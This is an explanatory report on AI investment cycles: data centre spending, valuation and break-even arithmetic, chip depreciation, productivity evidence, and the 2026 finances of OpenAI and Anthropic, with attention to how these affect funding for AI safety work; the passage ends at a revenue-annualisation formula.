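# AI Investment Cycles, the Pace of AI Progress and Funding for AI Safety

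## How money pays for AI progress and for safety work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay for computing power, buildings and staff well before they know what customers will spend on the result. Investors provide much of the money because they expect a profit later. In an investment cycle, spending on AI rises as investors' expectations rise, then falls when those expectations weaken or borrowing becomes harder.

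The investment cycle affects AI safety in two ways. Investment helps determine how quickly companies can build more capable systems, and so how soon any danger from those systems arrives. It also supplies a large part of safety funding, which here means money from any source for research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

Two overlapping groups of companies spend most of the money. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. The large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) build most of the data centres in which AI models run.

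### The funding loop

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power produces better AI. The loop has to start with finance, because a data centre earns nothing until it is built.

Investors provide finance when they expect a return that justifies the price they pay, and they can commit large sums within months. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged in early 2026. Lenders pay out the cash more slowly. They are releasing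 the $34.5 billion meant for chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

Frontier AI companies spend most of their money on computing power, or compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute to develop models, $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

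Construction is one of the longest delays. Among the large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of building to one gigawatt of power, enough for around a million homes, ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, though some of those dates are projections. Epoch AI allows a further 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Getting power can take longer than building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets, but an average national wait of four years for power.

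Once the chips are running, capability can follow fairly soon. A training run takes weeks or months, and testing adds to that.

The timing of revenue is harder to predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" might exist within one to two years. He was much less sure how long it would then take for trillions of dollars in revenue to follow. He said it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Some products sell much faster. You and Bye connect 2026 revenue growth with AI coding agents, which may have crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the following quarter.

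Investors then compare the revenue with what they had expected. Listed companies report their results every three months, and share prices can adjust within minutes of a report. But revenue can make demand look stronger than it is. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warns of circular financing among chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers. If a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the sale counts as revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

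Prices can change in a day, but a data centre that opens in 2028 may rest on a decision made in 2025, so companies have to guess how much capacity they will need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they often buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and risk shrinking their margins if they buy too much or losing customers to a rival if they buy too little. Because data centres take years to build, a fall in share prices has little immediate effect on the compute available for research. The effect comes later, as companies order fewer new data centres.

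AI companies may also be able to improve their models without waiting for customers to pay for the previous ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. This research would still need chips.

### Three sources of safety funding

Safety funding branches off from this loop at different points, and the delays differ accordingly.

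Money reaches safety work most directly through an AI company's budget. Safety researchers there share a pool of salaries and compute with the people who build and sell models, and managers can move staff or chips between the two groups within weeks. Some companies have legal duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes an obligation to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The obligation does not specify how much to spend on safety work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei has acknowledged the strain between safety and commercial pressure. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company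 is willing to give up for safety.

Private donors are another source of funding. When a donor's wealth is in AI or technology shares, the amount available for grants depends on share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect even if the companies have yet to make them. Such wealth can take years to reach a researcher. Founders and employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares freely until it lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026 in what Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) calls the largest flotation in history. Insiders commonly have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. The donor, or a foundation, must then choose whom to fund. If share prices fall, a foundation with cash reserves can keep its grants steady more easily than one that holds mostly shares.

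Governments pay for safety work out of taxes and borrowing. Of the three sources, their funding depends least on the loop. A slump may reduce tax receipts, but legislators set spending, usually once a year, and a serious AI incident could persuade them to raise it even during a market fall. A new programme can easily take a year or more to go from proposal to first grant.

### How a share price reflects expectations

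A simple formula shows why share prices can move so far when a company's current business has not changed. OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, from a free finance textbook, gives it under the name of the Gordon growth model:

**P = D / (r − g)**

P is the price of one share today. D is the dividend, the cash the company will pay on each share over the next year. The required return, r, is the yearly percentage that investors demand for holding a share with this much risk, and g is the yearly rate at which they expect the dividend to grow forever. The formula works only if r is larger than g.

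A share with a dividend of $3 next year, a required return of 10% and expected growth of 7% is priced at $3 divided by 0.03, or $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 6.6%, the price falls 12%, to $3 divided by 0.034, or about $88. The company's present profits and next year's dividend are unchanged.

The fall is large because the two rates are close together. If investors had initially expected growth of only 3%, the same cut of 0.4 percentage points would have lowered the price by about 5%. Shares priced for rapid growth are the most sensitive to small changes in investors' expectations, and most AI shares are priced this way.

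Analysts can also use the formula to work out the growth rate that a share's price implies, given the dividend and the required return, as the exam-preparation company IFT notes. In the example, a price of $100 implies growth of 7%, and a buyer can judge whether that is plausible.

No AI company can triple its revenue every year for ever, so analysts forecast the fast years one by one and apply the formula only to the slower growth that follows. Many young companies pay no dividend, so analysts instead use the cash that the company could eventually pay out. Valuations are still sensitive to growth, and this affects safety funding through donors. If a foundation held $10 billion of the shares in the example and gave away 5% of its wealth each year, its annual grants would fall from $500 million to $440 million.

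### Four kinds of bad news for investors

The same fall in a share price can result from cheaper AI, weaker revenue, tighter regulation or more expensive financing. These causes have different implications for the future of the technology, but the price alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Cheaper AI hurts companies that sell more expensive versions. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model on a tenth of the chips, investors may expect chipmakers to sell less and AI companies to charge less. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, and that it warns investors it might have to cut the price of tokens, the units of text it charges for. A gain in efficiency helps AI progress because each dollar buys more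 capability, and total spending on chips may rise if lower prices attract enough new use. But a price war without any gain in efficiency leaves companies with less money to train the next model.

Weaker revenue is harder to interpret. Customers may be buying less because the models have stopped improving, or because organisations are slow to change how they work. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, treats whether AI works and whether today's investments pay off as separate questions, and argues that the pace of adoption is what limits the payoff. Weaker revenue can even increase research at first. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, a company buys $100 billion of compute a year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If there are fewer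 customers, the idle chips go to research, so the company trains stronger models while it loses money. If there are more, less compute is left for research. The extra research can continue only as long as the company can pay its bills. Herrera and Kahn point out that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

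Tighter regulation can slow AI progress even if neither the technology nor the demand for it has changed. A law might postpone the release of a model, limit the size of training runs or hold up permits for data centres. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its total value. Progress slows for as long as the rule applies, which may be what the lawmakers intended, and can speed up again if they repeal it. A rule that requires safety testing also creates paid work for safety researchers, so safety funding could grow while AI shares fall.

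Financing may become more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI. When interest rates rise, investors can earn more elsewhere, so r goes up. In October 2026, during that autumn's falls in AI-related shares, Ma's *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (2026) quoted one market participant who could not say whether interest rates had already reached the breaking point or would reach it after rising another quarter or half of a percentage point. If r rose by half a percentage point in the example above, the $100 share would fall to about $86.

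Higher rates also make the next data centre more expensive. In Anthropic's chip financing, $24 billion of the debt pays 5.75% interest. Its holders are repaid before others, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover much of any shortfall. A smaller portion without those protections pays 8.5%. At that rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year. The large cloud companies were long less concerned about such costs because they could build from their own earnings, but this is changing. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that their infrastructure spending has been growing at about 70% a year and their operating cash flow, which Epoch AI defines as the cash a business generates before any investment, at about 23%. Epoch AI calculated these rates from company filings. The more these companies rely on outside investors, the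 more a rise in interest rates will slow construction and, one to several years later, AI progress.

### What a bubble is

A bubble is a period in which buyers pay more for an asset than its likely future profits justify, because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains that a high price is not enough to establish a bubble, since prices can also be high because investors expect large cash flows, because they accept a low return, or because the company has valuable opportunities to grow. The paper adds that a bubble can form in one layer of the industry but not others. Chipmakers may be earning real profits while start-ups that build applications on top of AI models struggle to stand out.

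Investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds, most simply by paying too much for their shares. If growth in the earlier example turns out to be 5% instead of 7%, the share is worth $60, and anyone who bought at $100 has lost 40%, even though the company still pays out more every year. Investors can also lose money if competition forces companies to pass most of the benefit on to customers through lower prices.

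An AI company can be right about everything else and still go bankrupt if it misjudges when revenue will arrive. Amodei gave Patel the example of Anthropic buying $1 trillion a year of compute because it expected $1 trillion in revenue. If revenue came to $800 billion, which would otherwise be an extraordinary commercial success, he said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

The Takshashila Institution considers it highly likely that AI infrastructure will outlast the firms that pay for it. A new owner who buys a data centre cheaply out of bankruptcy does not have to earn back what the first owner spent, and so can charge prices that would have ruined the first owner. The buildings and power connections are more durable than the chips, which lose value as newer ones appear. When AI firms fail, donors who hold their shares lose money along with other investors, so funding for safety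 work can shrink while AI systems continue to improve.

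## What data centre spending has cost and earned, 2023 to 2026

Most AI investment has gone into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023. They plan to spend nearly five times as much in 2026.

| Capital spending, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | 220 |
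| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft (calendar years) | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Total, rounded | 150 | 245 | 410 | 720–740 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' filings and results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) takes the plans for 2026 from the companies' October statements. Oracle, which is smaller, spent $21 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in the next.

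Spending is still accelerating. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. None has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely that year.

Some of this money is not spent on AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. The companies do not publish a figure for AI alone.

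The totals also leave out some data centres that the companies rent. Accountants generally treat a lease as a purchase, which counts as capital spending, if it covers most of a building's life, and as ordinary rent if it is shorter. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would assume its buildings last 25 years, up from 15, so more of its leases would count as ordinary rent. This lowered its forecast of capital spending for 2026 to $175 billion, although its building plans had not changed. In October it cut the forecast by another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

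### The AI revenue that companies disclose

Amazon and Microsoft have each published a total for AI sales. Amazon put AWS's annualised AI revenue at more than $25 billion in July 2026, up from more than $15 billion in the first quarter. The July figure was about 15% of AWS's annualised sales of $169 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April that the company's AI business had passed $37 billion a year in sales, up 123%, according to American Bazaar. Microsoft gave no new total on its July earnings call.

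Together the two figures come to $62 billion a year. The total is now higher, since both businesses were growing quickly, but each company decides for itself what counts as AI revenue. Amazon's AI figure leaves out the storage and ordinary processors bought by customers who rent AI chips, even when AI caused those sales. Software is also hard to classify. If Microsoft raises the price of an office subscription and adds an AI assistant, it has to decide how much of the payment counts as AI revenue.

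Alphabet and Meta do not give a comparable total. Alphabet reports sales for Google Cloud as a whole, which more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Meta makes most of its money from advertising, where better AI might help it sell more adverts or charge more for them. Meta told investors that Muse, its personal AI agent, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

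None of the four publishes the profit it makes on AI. They also say little about how much of their cloud revenue comes from frontier AI companies, which pay largely with investors' money. Microsoft said in July that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue over the previous year came from other customers, which leaves more than $21 billion from frontier AI companies.

### The sales needed to break even

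Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment and its investors require 10% a year. To break even, the equipment must return the $100 billion over its working life, plus 10% a year on whatever remains unpaid. The arithmetic is the same as for a mortgage with equal yearly payments:

**A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

A is the yearly payment, P is the sum invested, r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment earns money. For $100 billion at 10%, the yearly payment is about $26 billion over five years, or about $40 billion over three.

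Sales must be larger than the yearly payment, because they must also cover electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs equal half of sales, the margin before equipment costs is 50%, and the required sales are twice the yearly payment.

| Working life | Yearly payment on $100 billion | Yearly sales needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $53 billion |
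| 6 years | $23 billion | $46 billion |
| 25 years | $11 billion | $22 billion |

A margin of 65% would reduce the five-year requirement from $53 billion to $41 billion. A delay between spending and billing raises the requirement. Amazon told shareholders that it typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. If the equipment stands idle for a year, the unpaid sum and every later payment grow by 10%.

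Data centres combine chips with buildings that last much longer. Microsoft said in July that about two-thirds of its quarterly spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and Alphabet gave a similar split in October. The four companies will need about $310 billion of extra sales a year to break even on their 2026 spending if two-thirds of it goes on equipment that lasts five years and one-third on buildings that last 25. If the equipment lasts only three years, they will need about $445 billion.

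That is five to seven times the $62 billion that Microsoft and Amazon disclosed, but the comparison is too harsh. Most AI revenue in mid-2026 came from equipment that the companies bought in 2024 and 2025, and the $62 billion leaves out Alphabet and Meta. A fairer test is whether sales from 2027 grow fast enough to cover the spending of 2026.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made a simpler calculation in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He began with $150 billion, the annual rate of chip sales he expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reach by the end of 2024. He doubled it to cover a data centre's other costs, including buildings and energy, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the chips could make a 50% margin. The answer, $600 billion, was the revenue needed to pay back one year of chip purchases. He thought actual AI revenue was roughly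 $500 billion short.

Cahn's figure is now out of date. The roughly $730 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 already includes buildings, so only his second doubling is needed, which gives about $1.5 trillion. Earned over five years, that is a little under $300 billion a year, close to the $310 billion above. The methods differ in that Cahn's does not include the cost of capital and assumes that buildings wear out as quickly as chips.

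### How long a chip earns money

The sales needed to break even depend heavily on how long the chips last. If their working life falls from five years to three, the required sales rise by half.

Companies also have to choose a working life for chips in their accounts. They spread the cost over those years and deduct a share from profit each year, which is called depreciation. Alphabet uses six years for its servers, and Amazon uses five or six for chips and servers. Spreading $100 billion of chips over six years reduces annual profit by about $17 billion, compared with about $33 billion over three years. The choice doesn't change the cash the company has already paid.

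Companies also spread the cost of equipment over several years as depreciation, so profits do not yet reflect most of the recent spending. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending rose 114% in the third quarter of 2026, to $51.4 billion, while its depreciation rose 49%, to $8.4 billion. About 65% of its infrastructure spending that quarter was for servers and networking equipment. Spread evenly over six years, that equipment will add roughly $1.4 billion to each quarter's costs.

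The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that companies were overstating their profits by assuming their equipment would last too long. In his view, AI chips last two to three years before newer ones replace them. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development.

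Customers have nevertheless kept renting older chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original. This is good evidence that a chip can earn money for more than three years while capacity is scarce, but weaker evidence about what it would earn in a glut.

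A working chip can lose most of its value because customers compare its price with that of newer ones. Amazon says its Trainium3 chip gives 30–40% more performance for the money than Trainium2. If a new generation offered 35% more every 18 months, the owner of an older chip would have to cut its rent by about 18% a year to compete. In that case, $100 billion of chips with a six-year life would have to bring in $34 billion after running costs in the first year, compared with $23 billion a year if rents held steady. The dispute over whether chips stay useful for three years or six is partly about how fast rents will fall.

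A shortage of electricity can shorten a chip's useful life further. When a data centre has no spare power, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use to earn more, so the owner may replace it while it is still profitable. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects each data centre to house five or six generations of servers, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. The later generations should be more profitable because the building already exists, but Amazon will have to buy new servers each time.

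### Who carries the risk

The large cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, has fallen. Fitzgerald puts it at $62 billion for the four companies over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

The strain on cash varies between companies. Amazon's business generated $168 billion of cash over those twelve months, 29% more than in the previous year, but its free cash flow was still minus $42 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Microsoft said in July that it expected its free cash flow to stay positive through its financial year to June 2027.

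Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Rijo reports that the company raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, and bought back no stock. Part of the shortfall came from causes other than data centre spending, such as a build-up of inventory and a tax payment. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the results, although investors were also worried about slower growth in search advertising.

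Alphabet's shareholders carry most of this risk, since the company must pay its bondholders whether or not AI earns a profit. At the end of September, it also had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that the commitments run past 2031. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, puts the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Such contracts make a sudden stop in construction less likely and would make one more expensive.

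Separate companies hold some of the debt. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so it has to contribute about $8 billion. It will pay rent on the sites once they are finished, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. In Louisiana, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%, and bond investors supplied most of the money. Meta's own borrowings do not include the project's debt. Meta can end the lease after a few years, but it has guaranteed the investors part of the site's value if it does.

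Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, has grown with these arrangements. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimated in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing. These loans seldom trade, so their reported value may not change for some time after the borrower gets into difficulty. Pension funds and insurers, which supply much of the money, may be slow to learn of a loss.

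Suppliers take another kind of risk when they invest in their own customers. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS. Amazon's letter to shareholders cites that commitment as a reason to consider its spending predictable. But if OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon could lose a large customer and part of its investment, and it would be left with data centres it had built partly to serve OpenAI.

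Microsoft's order book has a similar weakness. In July 2026 it had $678 billion of unfulfilled contracts, 84% more than a year earlier. Without OpenAI the increase was 25%. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release gave a total of $677 billion for the end of September. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion at that point, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both companies depend on their customers to honour these contracts.

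Investments in AI companies also affect reported profits. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, and Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in the second quarter of 2026. Neither gain came from sales to customers. A fall in AI valuations would reverse some of these gains and make it harder for the AI companies to pay their cloud bills.

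Financial authorities have warned about these links. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside sources, mostly as debt. The Bank said a fall in AI share prices could lead to losses on that lending. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate correction in AI valuations, combined with tighter credit, could take 0.4 percentage points off global growth. The BIS economists were more reassuring about the largest companies, which had little debt relative to their profits. These warnings all came before Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative.

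### Returns to the firms that buy AI

Businesses and consumers outside the AI industry must ultimately supply the revenue. Studies of individual workers give the best evidence that AI is worth paying for, because researchers can compare workers who have it with similar workers who don't.

Customer support is one of the clearest examples of AI raising productivity. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains were largest for the least experienced agents and small for the most experienced. The company used an early model, so newer ones may do better.

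AI companies have found some of their most eager customers in programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks than those without one. The estimate is imprecise, and a completed task may be small.

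An experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR in early 2025 found the opposite. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026 METR reported that the same developers now appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included zero. Some developers had by then refused to do tasks without AI, so the experiment probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. The slowdown measured in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the developers' mistaken estimates are still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

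Gains for individual workers have been slow to appear in firms' results. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant change in earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

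*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They may not have noticed small improvements, and AI tools became much more capable towards the end of the period surveyed. Even so, the result suggests that most firms had not earned a large return on AI by the start of 2026.

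*The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, was much bleaker. It claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI, a figure that became famous in August 2025. The team reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

The 95% comes mainly from one finding about AI tools built for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a measurable benefit. The 5% is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot, and one in four of those that did run one succeeded.

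General chatbots did better in the same study, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. The study also found that staff at most of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, and any benefit from those would not count as a return on a company project. The sample was small and not random, and a project counted as successful only if it had a visible effect on profit within about six months. The NANDA project also develops technology for AI agents, which is close to what the study recommended that companies buy. The study is reasonable evidence that custom AI projects often stalled in early 2025, but not that 95% of AI spending was wasted.

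### Whether the spending is justified

The case for the spending rests on the growth of cloud sales. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, AWS's quarterly sales rose from about $33 billion to $46 billion. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports a 48% increase for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which brought its sales to $33 billion. Google Cloud's sales more than doubled from about $15 billion. The three platforms' combined annualised sales were over $155 billion higher than a year earlier.

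Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent about $337 billion in 2025. With the same mix of five-year equipment and 25-year buildings as before, they need about $143 billion of new sales a year to cover that spending. Their cloud sales alone grew enough to meet that figure, even though some of the spending went on warehouses and Google's own products. The calculation is generous to the companies in one respect, because some of the growth came from equipment they bought in 2024 or 2026.

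The new sales also appear to be profitable. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion after depreciation in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Jassy has said that margins on AI are slightly higher than those on ordinary cloud services were at the same stage. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, which gives the company good reason to build more.

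The case against starts with the roughly $590 billion that the same three companies plan to spend in 2026, which has yet to earn anything. To pay for it, they need roughly $250 billion of new yearly sales, or $360 billion if chips last three years instead of five. They need these sales in addition to those that pay for earlier equipment, and a larger budget in 2027 would raise the requirement again.

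If about two-thirds of Amazon's $220 billion budget for 2026 goes to AWS, that spending would require roughly $60 billion of new sales a year. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. From its current annualised sales of $184 billion, 40% growth would add about $74 billion in the first year, which is more than the amount required, and $103 billion in the second. Growth of 20% would add only $37 billion in the first year.

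Sceptics also doubt the quality of the demand, because part of the growth comes from AI companies that pay their cloud bills with money from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. Firms outside the industry have been slower to report gains from AI. A shortage of chips in 2026 could still be followed by a glut in 2028 if every supplier builds for the same customers.

On reasonable assumptions, cloud sales have grown fast enough to pay for the data centre spending up to 2025, but the spending of 2026 and 2027 will pay off only if sales keep growing at close to their present rate for several more years. If they don't, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can absorb large losses because they have profitable older businesses. Lenders to specialist data centre owners and AI companies that need to raise new money every year to pay for their computing have less protection.

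## Revenue and commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on if AI sells more slowly than they expect. Both have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing and have relied on investors for much of the money. In 2026, enough of their figures became public to compare what investors expected with what the companies had earned.

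The evidence on Anthropic is better than the evidence on OpenAI because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, though its third-quarter figures are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from investor documents leaked to the press. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) warns that such figures often depart from standard accounting.

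### Sales and losses in the third quarter

Anthropic sold more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and came much closer to covering its costs.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
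| Operating result including pay in shares | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |

The Anthropic figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The OpenAI figures come from investor documents described by the Wall Street Journal and summarised in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The adjusted results leave out share-based pay, and Anthropic's also leave out the cost of matching employees' donations to charity.

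Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as explaining that it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for the donations. Anthropic would have broken even if the short-term computing had cost 11% less.

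Until then, Anthropic had been ahead of its own forecasts. It had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together the company's finances from public reports. Revenue was $11.6 billion, and the profit was almost three-quarters higher than forecast. The company had not expected a full year of profit before 2028.

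Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but this figure is a poor measure of how its business performed. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, a form of debt that the holder can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

OpenAI's losses are harder to dismiss because they grew by $0.8 billion from the second quarter, even though its margin improved from −150%. The two margins imply that revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the quarters and that costs excluding stock-based compensation rose by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue.

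### Sales through cloud partners

Part of Anthropic's revenue lead comes from its accounting. Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms. OpenAI also makes some sales through partners. The partner keeps a share of what the customer pays.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

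The method changes the margin as well as the revenue. If the provider keeps $20 of the $100 and the AI company has $65 in other costs, the profit is $15 under either method, but the margin is 15% on revenue of $100 and 19% on revenue of $80.

The method of calculating revenue makes a large difference to OpenAI's figure. In September 2026 several outlets reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion, but in October it emerged that the figure was about $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure because investors wanted one they could compare with Anthropic's.

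If partner sales made up the same proportion throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion by Anthropic's method. That would shrink Anthropic's lead from $7 billion to $3 billion. OpenAI would still have lost $10.9 billion excluding stock-based compensation, or about 78 cents for every dollar of sales.

### How companies annualise revenue

Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report on how Anthropic calculates its annualised revenue, which the company calls run-rate revenue:

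**Annualised revenue = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscriptions**

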